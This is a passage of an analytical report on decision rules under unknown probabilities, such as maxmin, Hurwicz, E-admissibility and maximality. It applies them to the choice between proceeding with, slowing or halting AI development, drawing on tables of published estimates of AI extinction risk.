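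When asked, the philosopher David Thorstad put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Readers on a forum where many people worry about AI found this incredible, but it would not have placed him among the most sceptical tenth of the superforecasters in the XPT.

Other sceptics describe the risk in words rather than numbers. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of current AI methods, has called extinction "pretty unlikely" while rating the chance of an AI catastrophe on the scale of COVID as fairly high. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) calls predictions that AI will soon kill everyone irresponsible. He argues that present systems improve parts of their own machinery under human direction, which is far from a process that sustains its own acceleration. Klainerman doubts that superintelligence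 will arrive, whereas Andreessen doubts that a machine would have any motive to harm people once it did. A breakthrough in self-improving AI would therefore weaken Klainerman's case for a low estimate but not Andreessen's.

Sceptics tend not to give numbers, so a list of individuals' estimates leans high even if the compiler does not intend it to.

| Person and date | Figure | Event | Horizon | Condition | Basis |
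|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2024 | 99.9% | Destruction of humanity | 100 years | None stated | As journalists report it |
| Yudkowsky, 2023 | Above 95% | Extinction | None | Superintelligence built by current methods | Inferred |
| Soares, October 2026 | Above 50% | Extinction | 10 years | None | Stated |
| Turner, October 2026 | 33% | Extinction | 10 years | None | Stated, in a weak source |
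| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | Things go "really, really badly" | None | None | Stated |
| Bengio, 2023 | 20% | "Catastrophic" outcome | None | None | Stated |
| Musk, 2025 | 20% | "Annihilation" | None | None | Stated |
| Hinton, 2024 | 10% to 20% | Extinction | 30 years | None | Stated |
| Hinton, September 2026 | 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None | Endorsed when asked |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction | 10 years | None | Stated |
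| LeCun | Below 0.01% | Extinction | None | None | Inferred from asteroid remark |
| Thorstad | 0.00002% | Existential catastrophe | By 2070 | None | Stated |
| Andreessen, 2023 | 0% | AI decides to kill humanity | None | None | Inferred |

### Putting the figures on one scale

A conditional estimate becomes an unconditional one when we multiply it by the probability of its condition and add whatever risk remains if the condition fails. Let S be the arrival of superintelligence by 2100 and E extinction from AI by 2100:

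P(E) = P(S) × P(E given S) + P(not S) × P(E given not S)

Suppose someone sees a 60% chance of superintelligence by 2100 and a 95% chance that it would cause extinction. The chance of extinction from superintelligence is then 0.60 × 0.95, or 57%. If less capable systems carry a 1% risk in the other 40% of cases, the total rises to 57.4%. This calculation assumes that extinction would happen before the century ends, which is doubtful if superintelligence arrives in 2099.

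If the chance of superintelligence is only 10%, the same 95% chance that it would be fatal contributes 9.5% to the overall estimate. So a person who is nearly certain that superintelligence would be fatal can give almost the same overall estimate as someone who is certain it will arrive but thinks it has a 10% chance of being fatal. Signs that superintelligence was close would push the first person's estimate towards 95% but leave the second's at 10%.

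The conversion must stop partway for the three-policy example because p there assumes the present pace of development. The 60% should therefore be the chance of superintelligence at that pace, without a discount for possible government intervention. With the 95% figure, halting becomes better than proceeding once that chance exceeds about 42%, since 0.42 × 0.95 is roughly 0.40. Hardly anyone states an estimate in this form.

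Estimates of different events also need to be converted before they can be compared. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%. His colleague Ryan Greenblatt thinks literal extinction is about 25% likely if AI takes over, and Shlegeris mostly agrees. Multiplying the two gives about 9%. But Greenblatt's figure covers the three centuries after the takeover, so the 9% is the chance of a takeover in the next decade that eventually leads to extinction, not the chance that everyone is dead by 2036. A list that recorded only the 35% would put Shlegeris at more than three times Hubinger's minimum, although his estimate for extinction may be close to it.

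No formula reliably converts a risk estimate for one time horizon into an estimate for another. A constant 10% risk per decade from 2026 to 2100 would add up to about 54%. If the danger were instead limited to one critical period, after which humanity was safe, the risk by 2100 could be barely above 10%. The only certainty is that a person's estimate for 2100 must be at least as high as their ten-year estimate, because extinction by 2036 is also extinction by 2100.

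The ten-year estimates of Soares, Turner, Hubinger and Hinton can then be compared with one another and, as lower limits for 2100, with the XPT forecasts. Thorstad's, Bengio's and Amodei's figures include outcomes short of extinction, so they are upper limits on what each would say about extinction by the same date. The figures don't show how far below those limits the estimates for extinction would fall. Yudkowsky's figure can be placed on the same scale only after he, or someone on his behalf, supplies a probability of superintelligence. LeCun's and Andreessen's remarks are relevant to the debate, but other people supplied the numbers attributed to them.

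### Two group forecasts from 2026

Others who work on AI risk also give high estimates. In February 2026, ahead of the Summit on Existential Security, organisers surveyed people who lead work on AI safety and existential risk. They asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100", and 59 respondents let them publish their answers. The median was 25% and the mean 34%. The answers ranged from 5% to 95%, at least a quarter were 50% or higher, and nine people (15%) gave 70% or more.

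No answer was below 5%, which probably reflects who attends such a meeting. Someone who puts the risk at one in a million is unlikely to make a career of preventing it, and one invitee complained that the organisers had drawn on a single cluster of opinion. This selection is a reason to doubt that the respondents represent informed opinion in general, but not to dismiss their views, because they know the arguments well. The answers also depend on which outcomes the question covers. One respondent put extinction itself below 10% and assigned the rest of a much larger risk to disempowerment. The general existential-risk experts in the XPT gave a median of 4.75% for extinction alone, but they were different people answering in 2022, so the difference in wording may not explain the whole gap.

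The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, conducted between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The institute asked them to forecast the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe that kills over a tenth of the world's population within five years, with separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

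| Median expert's probability of a catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Almost any extinction would involve such a catastrophe, though a very gradual one, through falling births, might not. An expert who gives the catastrophe a 10% chance should therefore give extinction at most 10%, and the median for extinction should likewise be no higher than the median for the catastrophe. The panel's forecasts don't show how much lower the probability of extinction is. Forecasters who expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules thought that even the 10% death toll would be hard to reach, and extinction is harder.

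The same experts gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. That is 12 to 62 times the probability they gave for the larger catastrophe by the same year, depending on the scenario. A headline writer could accurately call any of these numbers the "risk of an AI disaster."

Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes a project in which AI systems forecast disasters short of extinction. They put the chance of AI killing about a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If extinction happened, no one would be left to check the forecasts of it. Harford likes the project because it also covers smaller losses, down to a thousand lives, which people can check against events.

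### The combined range

The width of the range now depends on which estimates we count. The first row below uses the medians of groups chosen for their expertise or forecasting record, at the longest horizon each was asked about, and omits the general public and the audience at Harvard. The second uses the spread that Kauk calculated from the 2023 survey. The third includes every estimate, whether or not the events and dates match.

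| How the range is built | Lowest | Highest | What the estimates concern | Set of priors, with the gaps filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group medians | 0.38% (XPT superforecasters) | 25% (safety leaders) | Extinction by 2100 at the bottom; extinction or disempowerment by 2100 at the top | Informative |
| Middle 90% of ESPAI 2023 | 0% | 70% | Extinction or disempowerment, no date | Wide, but excludes everything above 70% |
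| Every published figure | 0% | 100% | A mixture | Vacuous; near-vacuous without the exact 0s and 100s |

The first range would narrow to between 0.38% and 4.75% if we kept only the medians for extinction alone by 2100. All the medians lie below 40%, the probability above which halting does better than proceeding in the three-policy example. The other two ranges include values above and below 40%.

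Only the third range is near-vacuous, and the answers of exactly 0% and 100% make it strictly vacuous. A decision maker might reasonably treat those answers as rounding or typing errors, but the individuals' estimates make the other extremes harder to dismiss that way. Thorstad gave his 0.00002% deliberately, and Yampolskiy has staked his reputation on near certainty. These two figures alone span more than the working interval.

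These figures are weaker evidence that anyone's *unconditional* estimate of extinction this century is close to 100%. Yudkowsky's figure depends on superintelligence being built, and Yampolskiy's varies from one report to the next. The highest figure that an individual has stated plainly and without a condition is Soares's "more than 50%". Taken at its minimum, that figure would lower the top of the range from near certainty to just over 50%, which is still above 40%.

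## The case for acting on the worst estimate

In the three-policy example, maxmin selects halting whether the range stops near certainty or just above 50%. Over the working interval, the worst prior for proceeding is 99%, where proceeding is worth 1 and slowing is worth 40.3. Halting is worth 60 at every probability.

The table below applies the rule with other values from the top of the range. It uses each value as an estimate of p, although most of the questions that produced these values did not specify the pace of development.

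| Highest admitted probability | Where a figure of that size occurs | Worst case, proceed | Worst case, slow | Worst case, halt | Maxmin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.75% | Median of general existential-risk experts, XPT | 95.25 | 68.6 | 60 | Proceed |
| 25% | Median of safety leaders, 2026 | 75 | 62.5 | 60 | Proceed |
| 50% | Soares's minimum | 50 | 55 | 60 | Halt |
| 70% | Top of the middle 90%, ESPAI 2023 | 30 | 49 | 60 | Halt |
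| 99% | Top of the working interval | 1 | 40.3 | 60 | Halt |

The choice switches from proceeding to halting when the worst estimate reaches 40%. Slowing is never the best option, because it beats proceeding only from about 43%, where halting already beats both. The lowest estimates don't affect the choice, because the worst cases would be the same even if every optimist moved from 1% to zero.

Acting on the worst estimate means ignoring the optimists' estimates, which needs a good defence. One defence is based on how people choose when they don't know the odds, and another on what makes catastrophes special.

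### Bets with unknown odds

In 1961 Daniel Ellsberg, an economist at the RAND Corporation, described a hypothetical experiment in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and a second holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Correctly guessing the colour of a ball drawn from either urn wins $100. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on red from the known urn than from the unknown one, and they feel the same about black. No single probability explains both preferences, because the first suggests that they think less than half of the balls in the unknown urn are red, and the second suggests that they think less than half are black.

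The other experiment uses one urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. People commonly prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. But they also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow", even though the second pair only adds the same prize for yellow to each of the first two bets. This breaks the statistician Leonard Savage's sure-thing principle, which requires people to ignore any payoff that two options share when choosing between them.

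Maxmin predicts all these choices because it ranks each bet by its lowest expected payoff over a set of priors. A bet on red from the three-colour urn has an expected payoff of $33, while the expected payoff of a bet on black could be zero. "Black or yellow" has an expected payoff of $67 however the 60 balls divide, while "red or yellow" could have one as low as $33. Ranking the bets by their lowest actual payoff would not explain the choices, as Ellsberg pointed out, since every bet can pay nothing.

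Ellsberg gathered his answers informally, though he cited a nearly identical experiment that supported them. Some of his subjects, including the economist Paul Samuelson, obeyed Savage's axioms, and a minority preferred the unknown urn. But many of those who broke the axioms, including Savage himself, wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis*, grants that avoiding unknown odds may be irrational in a laboratory, where subjects know exactly what could be in the urn. He argues that outside the laboratory, two models with completely different implications are a sign that we don't understand the situation, and that the truth may differ from both. This applies well to AI extinction, where forecasters disagree about how it would happen as well as how likely it is. Ellsberg also expected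 ambiguity, his term for a lack of reliable information about likelihoods, to be high where people's expectations "differ widely".

### What the axioms require

In their 1986 working paper *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, which became their 1989 article, Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people facing the unknown urn have too little information to form a single prior, so they consider several and judge each bet by the prior least favourable to it.

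Four of the six axioms also hold for ordinary maximisers of expected utility. The person can rank all acts consistently. An act that is at least as good as another in every state of the world ranks at least as high. The person prefers at least one act to another. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs everything else, which rules out treating extinction as infinitely bad.

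The axiom of uncertainty aversion concerns hedging. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black from the unknown urn, and is assigned one of the two bets by a fair coin toss. Whatever the urn holds, their chance of winning is one half. The axiom requires them to like this mixture at least as much as either bet, and most of Ellsberg's subjects would like it more, since it offers the same chance as a bet on the known urn.

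Preferring the same mixture violates the usual independence axiom, under which two equally good acts stay equally good when we mix each with any third act. If the third act is the bet on black, mixing it with the bet on red gives an even chance of winning, but mixing it with itself leaves it unchanged. Someone who dislikes unknown odds will prefer the even chance. Certainty independence avoids the conflict because it covers only third acts with a sure payoff, which can't hedge a bet.

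Lowest expected utilities behave as these two axioms require. For an even mixture of acts a and b,

min EU(½a + ½b) ≥ ½ min EU(a) + ½ min EU(b)

The left side evaluates the whole mixture under a single prior, while the right side evaluates each act under its own worst prior. If b has a sure payoff, the two sides are equal. The converse, that preferences obeying the axioms always fit some set of priors, is the harder part of the theorem. Only one such set is closed and convex, meaning that it has no gaps.

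Even some people who accept aversion to uncertainty criticize certainty independence. *A Rank-Dependent Theory for Decision under Risk and Ambiguity* (2023) explains why the economists Maccheroni, Marinacci and Rustichini replaced it with a weaker axiom in 2006. If we mix an uncertain act with a large enough share of a sure payoff, almost no ambiguity remains, so a person might stop minding it. Ellsberg imagines a cautious chooser who would trust their best estimate "if we were betting with pennies" but wants to know the worst when the stakes are high. The weaker axiom allows this change of attitude, which certainty independence rules out. Accepting the weaker axiom does little to weaken the case for caution about extinction, since someone can be cautious there without acting on the worst estimate in every trivial choice.

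A larger problem is that the theorem doesn't connect the set of priors to the published estimates. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the set from a person's preferences, so their theorem gives a government minister no reason to fill it with survey answers. A minister who had read every survey and remained unworried could satisfy all the axioms with a set whose highest probability of extinction is 5%.

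Gilboa and Schmeidler also mention a reading in which the set is given at the start, as the possible probability distributions in a statistical problem. Their result then supports a similar rule that the statistician Abraham Wald had proposed for cases where no prior is available. But those distributions are hypotheses about how data arise, so even on this reading a forecaster's opinion does not automatically belong in the set.

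*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards of rational choice that can use the same set of priors. Choosing one act over another is objectively rational if the first act's expected utility is at least as high as the second's under every prior. It is subjectively rational if the first act's lowest expected utility across the priors is at least as high as the second's. For any two of the three policies, which has the higher expected utility depends on the prior chosen from the working interval. Halting is therefore rational only in the subjective sense, and its supporters can't claim that the estimates themselves favour it.

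### Catastrophes with unknown probabilities

In *Maximin*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2020) called a similar rule generally "a terrible idea" for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, but he found it attractive under four conditions. In two of them, ordinary cost-benefit analysis may already justify eliminating the worst case, either because it is so bad or because it is both bad and likely enough. The other two are fat-tailed distributions, in which very bad outcomes are likelier than merely bad ones, and Knightian uncertainty, in which people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them.

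In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, Sunstein (2024) bases this argument on Knightian uncertainty, with AI among his examples. He considers a probability that could be anywhere from 1% to 99% close to pure uncertainty, and the range used in this report is slightly wider.

His rule, maximin, compares the worst outcomes of each option, whereas maxmin compares their worst expected utilities. The two agree when the set of priors is vacuous, because one admitted prior then makes the worst outcome certain. They can disagree when the range of priors is narrower. If the highest admitted probability of extinction is 10%, the worst outcome of proceeding is still extinction, so maximin selects halting, but the worst expected utility of proceeding is 90, so maxmin selects proceeding.

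Sunstein builds on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought maximin plausible when the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little for gains beyond the minimum that the rule secures, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the alternatives. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates the idea with two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. Without any probabilities, most people would take the second.

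AI fits this pattern in that the probabilities are unknown and extinction is unacceptable, but people do care about the gains. In the three-policy example, halting gives up 40 points out of a possible 100, and Sunstein expects that eliminating AI's worst cases would sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. But the rule would be trivial if it applied only where precautions sacrificed almost nothing, so he asks how much worse the worst case is and how much we lose by avoiding it.

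By that test, halting gains more than it loses, because it raises the worst outcome from 0 to 60 and lowers the best from 100 to 60. If a halted future were worth only 45, halting would gain 45 and lose 55, and the test would count against it. Halting would still be the maxmin choice, because 45 is more than the 40.3 that slowing guarantees. So Sunstein's argument supports a less demanding rule than maxmin.

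Economists such as Milton Friedman have denied that Knightian uncertainty exists, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they assign. Sunstein replies that an observer could also infer probabilities from his Labradors' choices, but this would not show that the dogs never face Knightian uncertainty. The choices of Ellsberg's subjects are more direct evidence against Friedman's view, because no set of probabilities fits what they chose.

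Sunstein accepts that pure uncertainty is rare in regulation and doesn't claim that rationality requires maximin. He concludes that when the probability of catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, strong protective measures are reasonable, even if this means taking too many precautions.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, applies maximin to AI. He says a survey found that a majority of AI experts put the chance of extinction or its equivalent at 10% or more. In the 2023 ESPAI round, a majority did so on the question about loss of control (51%) but not on the general question (47%), and a majority makes no difference under maximin anyway. He also uses the rule to support California's proposed SB 1047, which he describes as a small step that would impose basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. But a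 mild safety law would probably leave the worst case almost as bad as if development proceeded without it. If halting is also an option, the same argument that favors SB 1047 over doing nothing favors halting over SB 1047.

### One extreme respondent

Under maxmin, a single pessimist can decide the outcome. Suppose a thousand experts all put p at 39%. The worst case for proceeding is 61, so the rule favors proceeding. If instead 999 of them say zero and one says 41%, the worst case falls to 59 and the rule favors halting, even though the second group is far less worried. Larger surveys are more likely to include such a respondent.

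Defenders can reply that some estimates should be left out of the set. Ellsberg includes only distributions that still seem "reasonable" given the decision maker's information, and Gardiner requires the threat to be realistic. A decision maker can therefore ask the pessimist for reasons and leave out an estimate that turns out to have been made carelessly or on a whim.

For AI, leaving out one answer would not help the optimists much. About one in twenty ESPAI respondents gave 70% or more on the general question in 2023. To avoid halting under maxmin, the decision maker would have to exclude every estimate above 40%, which means rejecting a body of opinion and not just an outlier. That may be justified, but it would need an argument other than maxmin.

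### A second catastrophe

Halting is worth 60 in both columns only because the payoff table contains a single catastrophe. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) frames a treaty to stop work towards superintelligence in a similar way. It lists human extinction as the consequence of wrongly continuing. For wrongly halting, it lists lost economic, military, political, scientific and medical benefits, and the risk of falling behind countries that do not comply. Because extinction appears on only one side, a rule that avoids the worst case will favour the treaty.

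But a halted world could still suffer a different catastrophe. In May 2026 the Australian minister Andrew Leigh named an engineered pandemic and rogue AI as the most likely ways for humanity to end in the next hundred years, according to Michael West Media's *Fears rogue AI could lead to ultimate demise of humans* (2026). Suppose such a pandemic has a utility of 0 and more advanced AI would prevent it. This assumption favors AI, since AI might also help somebody engineer a pandemic. If q is the probability that the pandemic strikes a halted world, the expected utility of halting is 60(1 − q). The table shows how the choice under maxmin then depends on the range of q.

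| Highest admitted value of q | Policies that avert the pandemic | Worst case, proceed | Worst case, slow | Worst case, halt | Maxmin's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Not applicable | 1 | 40.3 | 60 | Halt |
| 10% | Proceeding and slowing | 1 | 40.3 | 54 | Halt |
| 99% | Proceeding and slowing | 1 | 40.3 | 0.6 | Slow |
| 99% | Proceeding only | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Proceed |

If slowing and proceeding would both avert the pandemic, the rule leads to slowing instead of halting once q could exceed about 33%. If only proceeding would avert it, the rule can lead to proceeding, the policy it seemed certain to rule out. The rule can therefore lead to any of the three policies, even though the estimates of AI risk are the same in every row.

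A defender of maxmin can say this is the right result. If we can't rule out a 99% chance of a pandemic, we shouldn't treat a halted world as safe. We also know more about pandemics than about superintelligence, so a narrower range for q seems justified. Leigh cited the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six for human extinction from all causes this century. Even if the pandemic accounted for all of that, halting would be worth 50 and would still be the better choice.

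This helps only if the width of a range reflects how well people understand the danger. Thousands of researchers have given estimates for AI, ranging from 0% to 100%. A danger with only one published estimate has no range, however poorly people understand it. Giving every poorly understood danger a wide range would be more consistent, but then most policies would have a worst case near zero, and the choice between them would depend on differences as small as that between 1 and 0.6. Sunstein similarly warns that a society that paid to eliminate one potential catastrophe of unknown probability after another might have no money left for lesser disasters with a 90% chance of happening.

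The payoff of 60 also assumes that everyone halts. If one country halts while its rivals proceed, its people still face the danger from the rivals' AI, so the worst case for halting may be little better than the worst case for proceeding.

### Giving the best case some weight

When the probabilities of extinction under consideration run from near zero to near one, maxmin gives almost no weight to what AI could achieve if all goes well. If the payoff from proceeding when AI is benign rises from 100 to 1,000, the worst-case expected payoff of proceeding rises only from 1 to 10. Maxmin would favor proceeding only if the benign payoff exceeded 6,000.

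Economists made a similar complaint against Rawls, arguing that only someone infinitely averse to risk would choose by the worst case. Sunstein replies that the complaint assumes known probabilities, which are missing under Knightian uncertainty, though he thinks it has some force when the possible probabilities are all small. The complaint does not apply to maxmin in general. If the highest admitted probability of extinction is 10%, the rule allows going ahead, even though the risk could be that high. The extreme caution comes from applying the rule to a very wide range of probabilities.

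Farber calls maximin "a blunt tool" and discusses an alternative that also takes account of the best case. *Decision Making under Uncertainty* (2020) traces it to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1951. The Hurwicz rule gives a weight w, between 0 and 1, to an act's lowest expected utility and the remaining weight to its highest:

H(a) = w × min EU(a, p) + (1 − w) × max EU(a, p)

With w = 1 the rule is maxmin, and with w = 0 it uses only the best case. Over the working interval, the expected utility of proceeding ranges from 1 to 99.99, so proceeding scores 99.99 − 98.99w. Halting always scores 60, which is higher than proceeding when w is greater than about 0.40. Slowing never scores higher than both.

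So halting does not require extreme pessimism. The rule scores a bet on the unknown urn at 100(1 − w) and a bet on the known urn at 50. Someone with w = 0.45 would prefer the unknown urn, unlike most of Ellsberg's subjects, but would still halt AI.

The Hurwicz rule uses only the two ends of the range, so it is as sensitive as maxmin to one extreme pessimist, and also sensitive to one extreme optimist. The weight is also hard to justify. Farber quotes the economist Nicholas Stern, who says it would reflect concern about the size of the threat, pessimism, and perhaps a hunch about which probabilities are more plausible. In the three-policy example, no policy does better as p rises, so choosing a weight amounts to choosing a single probability between 0.01% and 99%. A weight of 0.40 on the high estimate corresponds to a probability of about 40%, and equal weights correspond to 49.5%, the average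 of the two extremes.

Ellsberg objected that maximin alone would "ignore entirely those probability judgments for which there is evidence", and proposed a compromise that also gives moderate estimates a role. His rule takes a weighted average of an act's expected utility under the decision maker's best estimate and its lowest expected utility over the reasonable priors. The more confident the decision maker is in the best estimate, the more weight it gets. Suppose the best estimate of p is 5%. Proceeding is worth 95 at that estimate and 1 in the worst case, so it beats halting if the weight on the best estimate is above about 0.63.

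Someone who favors using a single probability would object that a best estimate of 5% already allows for the worst possibilities, so this rule counts them twice. Ellsberg answers on behalf of the cautious decision maker that the best estimate may rest on very little evidence, so it is sensible to prefer acts that don't turn out terribly if it is wrong. But his rule still needs a best estimate, and the decision maker adopted a set of priors because they could not settle on one.

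## The case for permitting whatever some estimate supports

A decision maker can apply E-admissibility or maximality without choosing a best estimate or deciding how much weight to give the worst one. Under either rule, someone who has read the surveys and cannot choose between estimates of 1% and 60% may rationally proceed or halt.

The case for these rules starts from the claim that evidence can be too unspecific to support one exact probability. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues against imprecise probabilities but first illustrates why people want them. A stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste out of a bag, then a live jellyfish, then a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact probability that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 18% or 54%, looks arbitrary, and a cleverer person with the same evidence would be no better placed to choose one.

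Estimates of AI extinction are open to the same complaint, since there are no past cases to count and the XPT's forecasters hardly changed their forecasts after months of argument. Elga quotes several philosophers who think that beliefs should be as indefinite as the evidence behind them. One of them, James Joyce, who defended imprecise probabilities at length in 2010, holds that people with ambiguous or incomplete evidence should keep every probability assignment that the evidence does not exclude. Walley considers lack of information the most important source of imprecision. Levi adds that declining to give a number can come from "a very clear and cool judgment" rather than confusion.

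These are claims about belief, and the permissive rules also need a step from belief to choice. Levi holds that an act remains permissible as long as some prior that favours it does. A decision maker could forbid such an act only by relying on something besides the evidence. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, objects that maxmin relies on extreme pessimism, which rationality may allow but surely does not require. The permissive rules let pessimists halt without requiring everyone else to do the same.

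### What the two rules permit

The table gives the expected utility of each policy at seven probabilities that AI built at the present pace would be fatal.

| p | Proceed | Slow | Halt | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.99 | 70.0 | 60 | Proceed |
| 20% | 80 | 64 | 60 | Proceed |
| 33.3% (one third) | 66.7 | 60 | 60 | Proceed |
| 40% | 60 | 58 | 60 | Proceed and halt tie |
| 42.9% (three sevenths) | 57.1 | 57.1 | 60 | Halt |
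| 70% | 30 | 49 | 60 | Halt |
| 99% | 1 | 40.3 | 60 | Halt |

Proceeding is best when the estimate is below 40% and halting is best when it is above, so E-admissibility permits both over the working interval but forbids slowing, which is never best. Maximality permits slowing as well as the other two, because neither of them beats it across the whole interval. Slowing is better than halting when the estimate is below one third, and better than proceeding when it is above three sevenths.

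Forbidding the middle course may seem odd, because slowing falls short of the best policy by at most 30 points, whatever the probability of extinction. Halting can fall short by 40 and proceeding by 59. Someone who wanted to limit the damage from guessing wrong would therefore have a reason to slow down. That reason doesn't count under E-admissibility, which permits an act only if it is best under some prior.

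Permitting two policies is different from treating them as equally good. If a decision maker were indifferent between proceeding and halting, raising the value of halting from 60 to 61 would make halting the better choice. Under the permissive rules, that change only moves the break-even probability from 40% to 39%, and both policies remain permissible. Mogensen therefore counts someone as indifferent between two acts only if they have the same expected utility under every prior.

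E-admissibility and maximality also give a single extreme respondent less power than maxmin does. In the earlier case of 999 experts who say zero and one who says 41%, they permit halting but do not require it. But they would also permit proceeding if 999 experts said 99% and one said 1%. An AI company that wanted to go ahead would need only one optimist whose estimate it could not reasonably exclude.

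### Lotteries between policies

Maximality permits slowing only because the decision maker has to pick one of three fixed policies. Suppose they could also hold a lottery with a 30% chance of proceeding and a 70% chance of halting. The expected utility of the lottery is

0.3 × 100(1 − p) + 0.7 × 60 = 72 − 30p

Slowing is worth 70 − 30p, so the lottery is better by 2 points at every probability p. Once the lottery is an option, maximality forbids slowing too.

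Some lottery between proceeding and halting would have beaten slowing even if the payoffs had been a little different. Proceeding and halting are both worth 60 when p is 40%, so every lottery between them is also worth 60 there. The lottery's odds determine how steeply its value falls as p rises, from not at all to as steeply as proceeding. One lottery's value must therefore fall at the same rate as slowing's. Since slowing is worth only 58 when p is 40%, that lottery is worth 2 more than slowing at every p.

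E-admissibility and maximality permit exactly the same acts when the options form a convex set, meaning that any lottery between two options is also an option, and the set of priors is convex and includes its boundary. Walley proved this general result in his 1991 book, and Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove it again in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*. The working interval meets the condition on priors because it includes both endpoints.

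Whether the set of priors includes its boundary can matter when there are more than two states of the world. Schervish and colleagues construct a case with three states and three acts, one of which ties for best under only one prior, on the edge of the set. If we remove that prior, E-admissibility forbids the act, but maximality still permits it because no lottery between the other two acts beats it under every remaining prior.

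Troffaes uses lotteries to argue against maximality. In his coin example, a lottery between two of the bets has an expected payoff of 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails. That beats a sure payoff of 2.35, which maximality permits when lotteries aren't available, so he doubts that the sure payoff should count as optimal.

How strong this argument is for AI policy depends on whether the lottery is a real option. It is hard to imagine a government letting a random draw decide whether to risk extinction, or keeping to the result if it disliked it. Stopping 70% of AI laboratories would not be a substitute for the lottery, because the other 30% might still cause the catastrophe. The case against slowing also depends on small differences in the payoffs. If slowing were worth 3 points more in each column, it would be the best policy for probabilities between about 39% and 43%, and both rules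 would permit it. Nobody can estimate the value of these futures to within 3 points, so the table is a poor basis for ruling out slowing.

### Dividing a budget

Maxmin can select an act that E-admissibility forbids. Suppose a foundation can spend its budget on present aid, defences against dangerous AI, or both, but running two programmes would lose some of the money to overheads.

| Use of the budget | Payoff if AI is benign | Payoff if it is fatal | Lowest expected utility over the working interval | Probabilities at which it is best |
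|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present aid | 100 | 0 | 1 | Below 47% |
| AI defence | 20 | 90 | 20 | Above 47% |
| Split | 50 | 50 | 50 | None |

Maxmin selects the split, which has the highest worst case. But at every probability, one of the undivided budgets, present aid or defence, beats the split by at least 2.9 points. Aid is better than the split at every probability below 50%, and defence is better at every probability above 43%. The better of the two is worth least at 8/17, or about 47%, where each is worth 52.9.

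E-admissibility therefore forbids the split, while maximality permits it. Levi writes of the other two camps that "maximiners mandate what maximalists allow".

Teddy Seidenfeld, one of Levi's co-authors, compared maxmin with E-admissibility in a 2004 article and argued against using maxmin in sequences of decisions. His paper with Schervish and Levi links this problem to maxmin's violation of the independence axiom. Under E-admissibility, if two acts are both impermissible, a lottery between them is impermissible too, but maxmin can permit such a lottery. For example, a lottery with a 7/17 chance of funding aid and a 10/17 chance of funding defence is worth 52.9 at every probability, so maxmin prefers it to the split, even though it rejects both aid and defence in favour of the split.

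The foundation's preference will change after the draw. If the draw favours aid, the worst case is 1, and if it favours defence, the worst case is 20. Either way, under maxmin, the foundation will now prefer the split. If it can change its mind, it will therefore end up with 50, when it could have had 52.9 by keeping to the result.

A defender of maxmin can reply that the split works like insurance, because it guarantees 50, while choosing aid could leave the foundation with an expected utility of 1. Another act would be better if the foundation knew the probability, but it doesn't, so that fact is little help. E-admissibility requires the foundation to give up the guaranteed 50 so that its choice is best under some prior, and that is a real loss.

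Maxmin and E-admissibility no longer conflict if the decision maker can choose by lottery and will abide by the result. Any act that maxmin selects is maximal, and by Walley's theorem every maximal act is then E-admissible. In the budget example, maxmin would select the lottery worth 52.9, which is worth the same as aid and defence at an estimate of 47%.

### Do the rules permit too much?

Over the working interval, maximality rules out no option in either example, and E-admissibility rules out only the middle course. Under either rule, both halting and proceeding are rational, which gives a minister deciding whether to halt AI very little guidance.

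Levi answers with the second stage of his theory, in which the agent chooses only among the E-admissible acts. The agent can compare these acts by their security, meaning how well each does in the worst case. In the three-policy example, proceeding and halting pass the first stage. Their lowest expected utilities are 1 and 60, so the security test selects halting, as maxmin does. Comparing their worst payoffs, 0 and 60, gives the same result.

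In the budget example, maxmin selects the split, but Levi's theory selects defence, because the split fails the first stage and defence has a better worst case than aid. Adding a security test to maximality, by contrast, would always give the same answer as maxmin, because maxmin's choice is always maximal.

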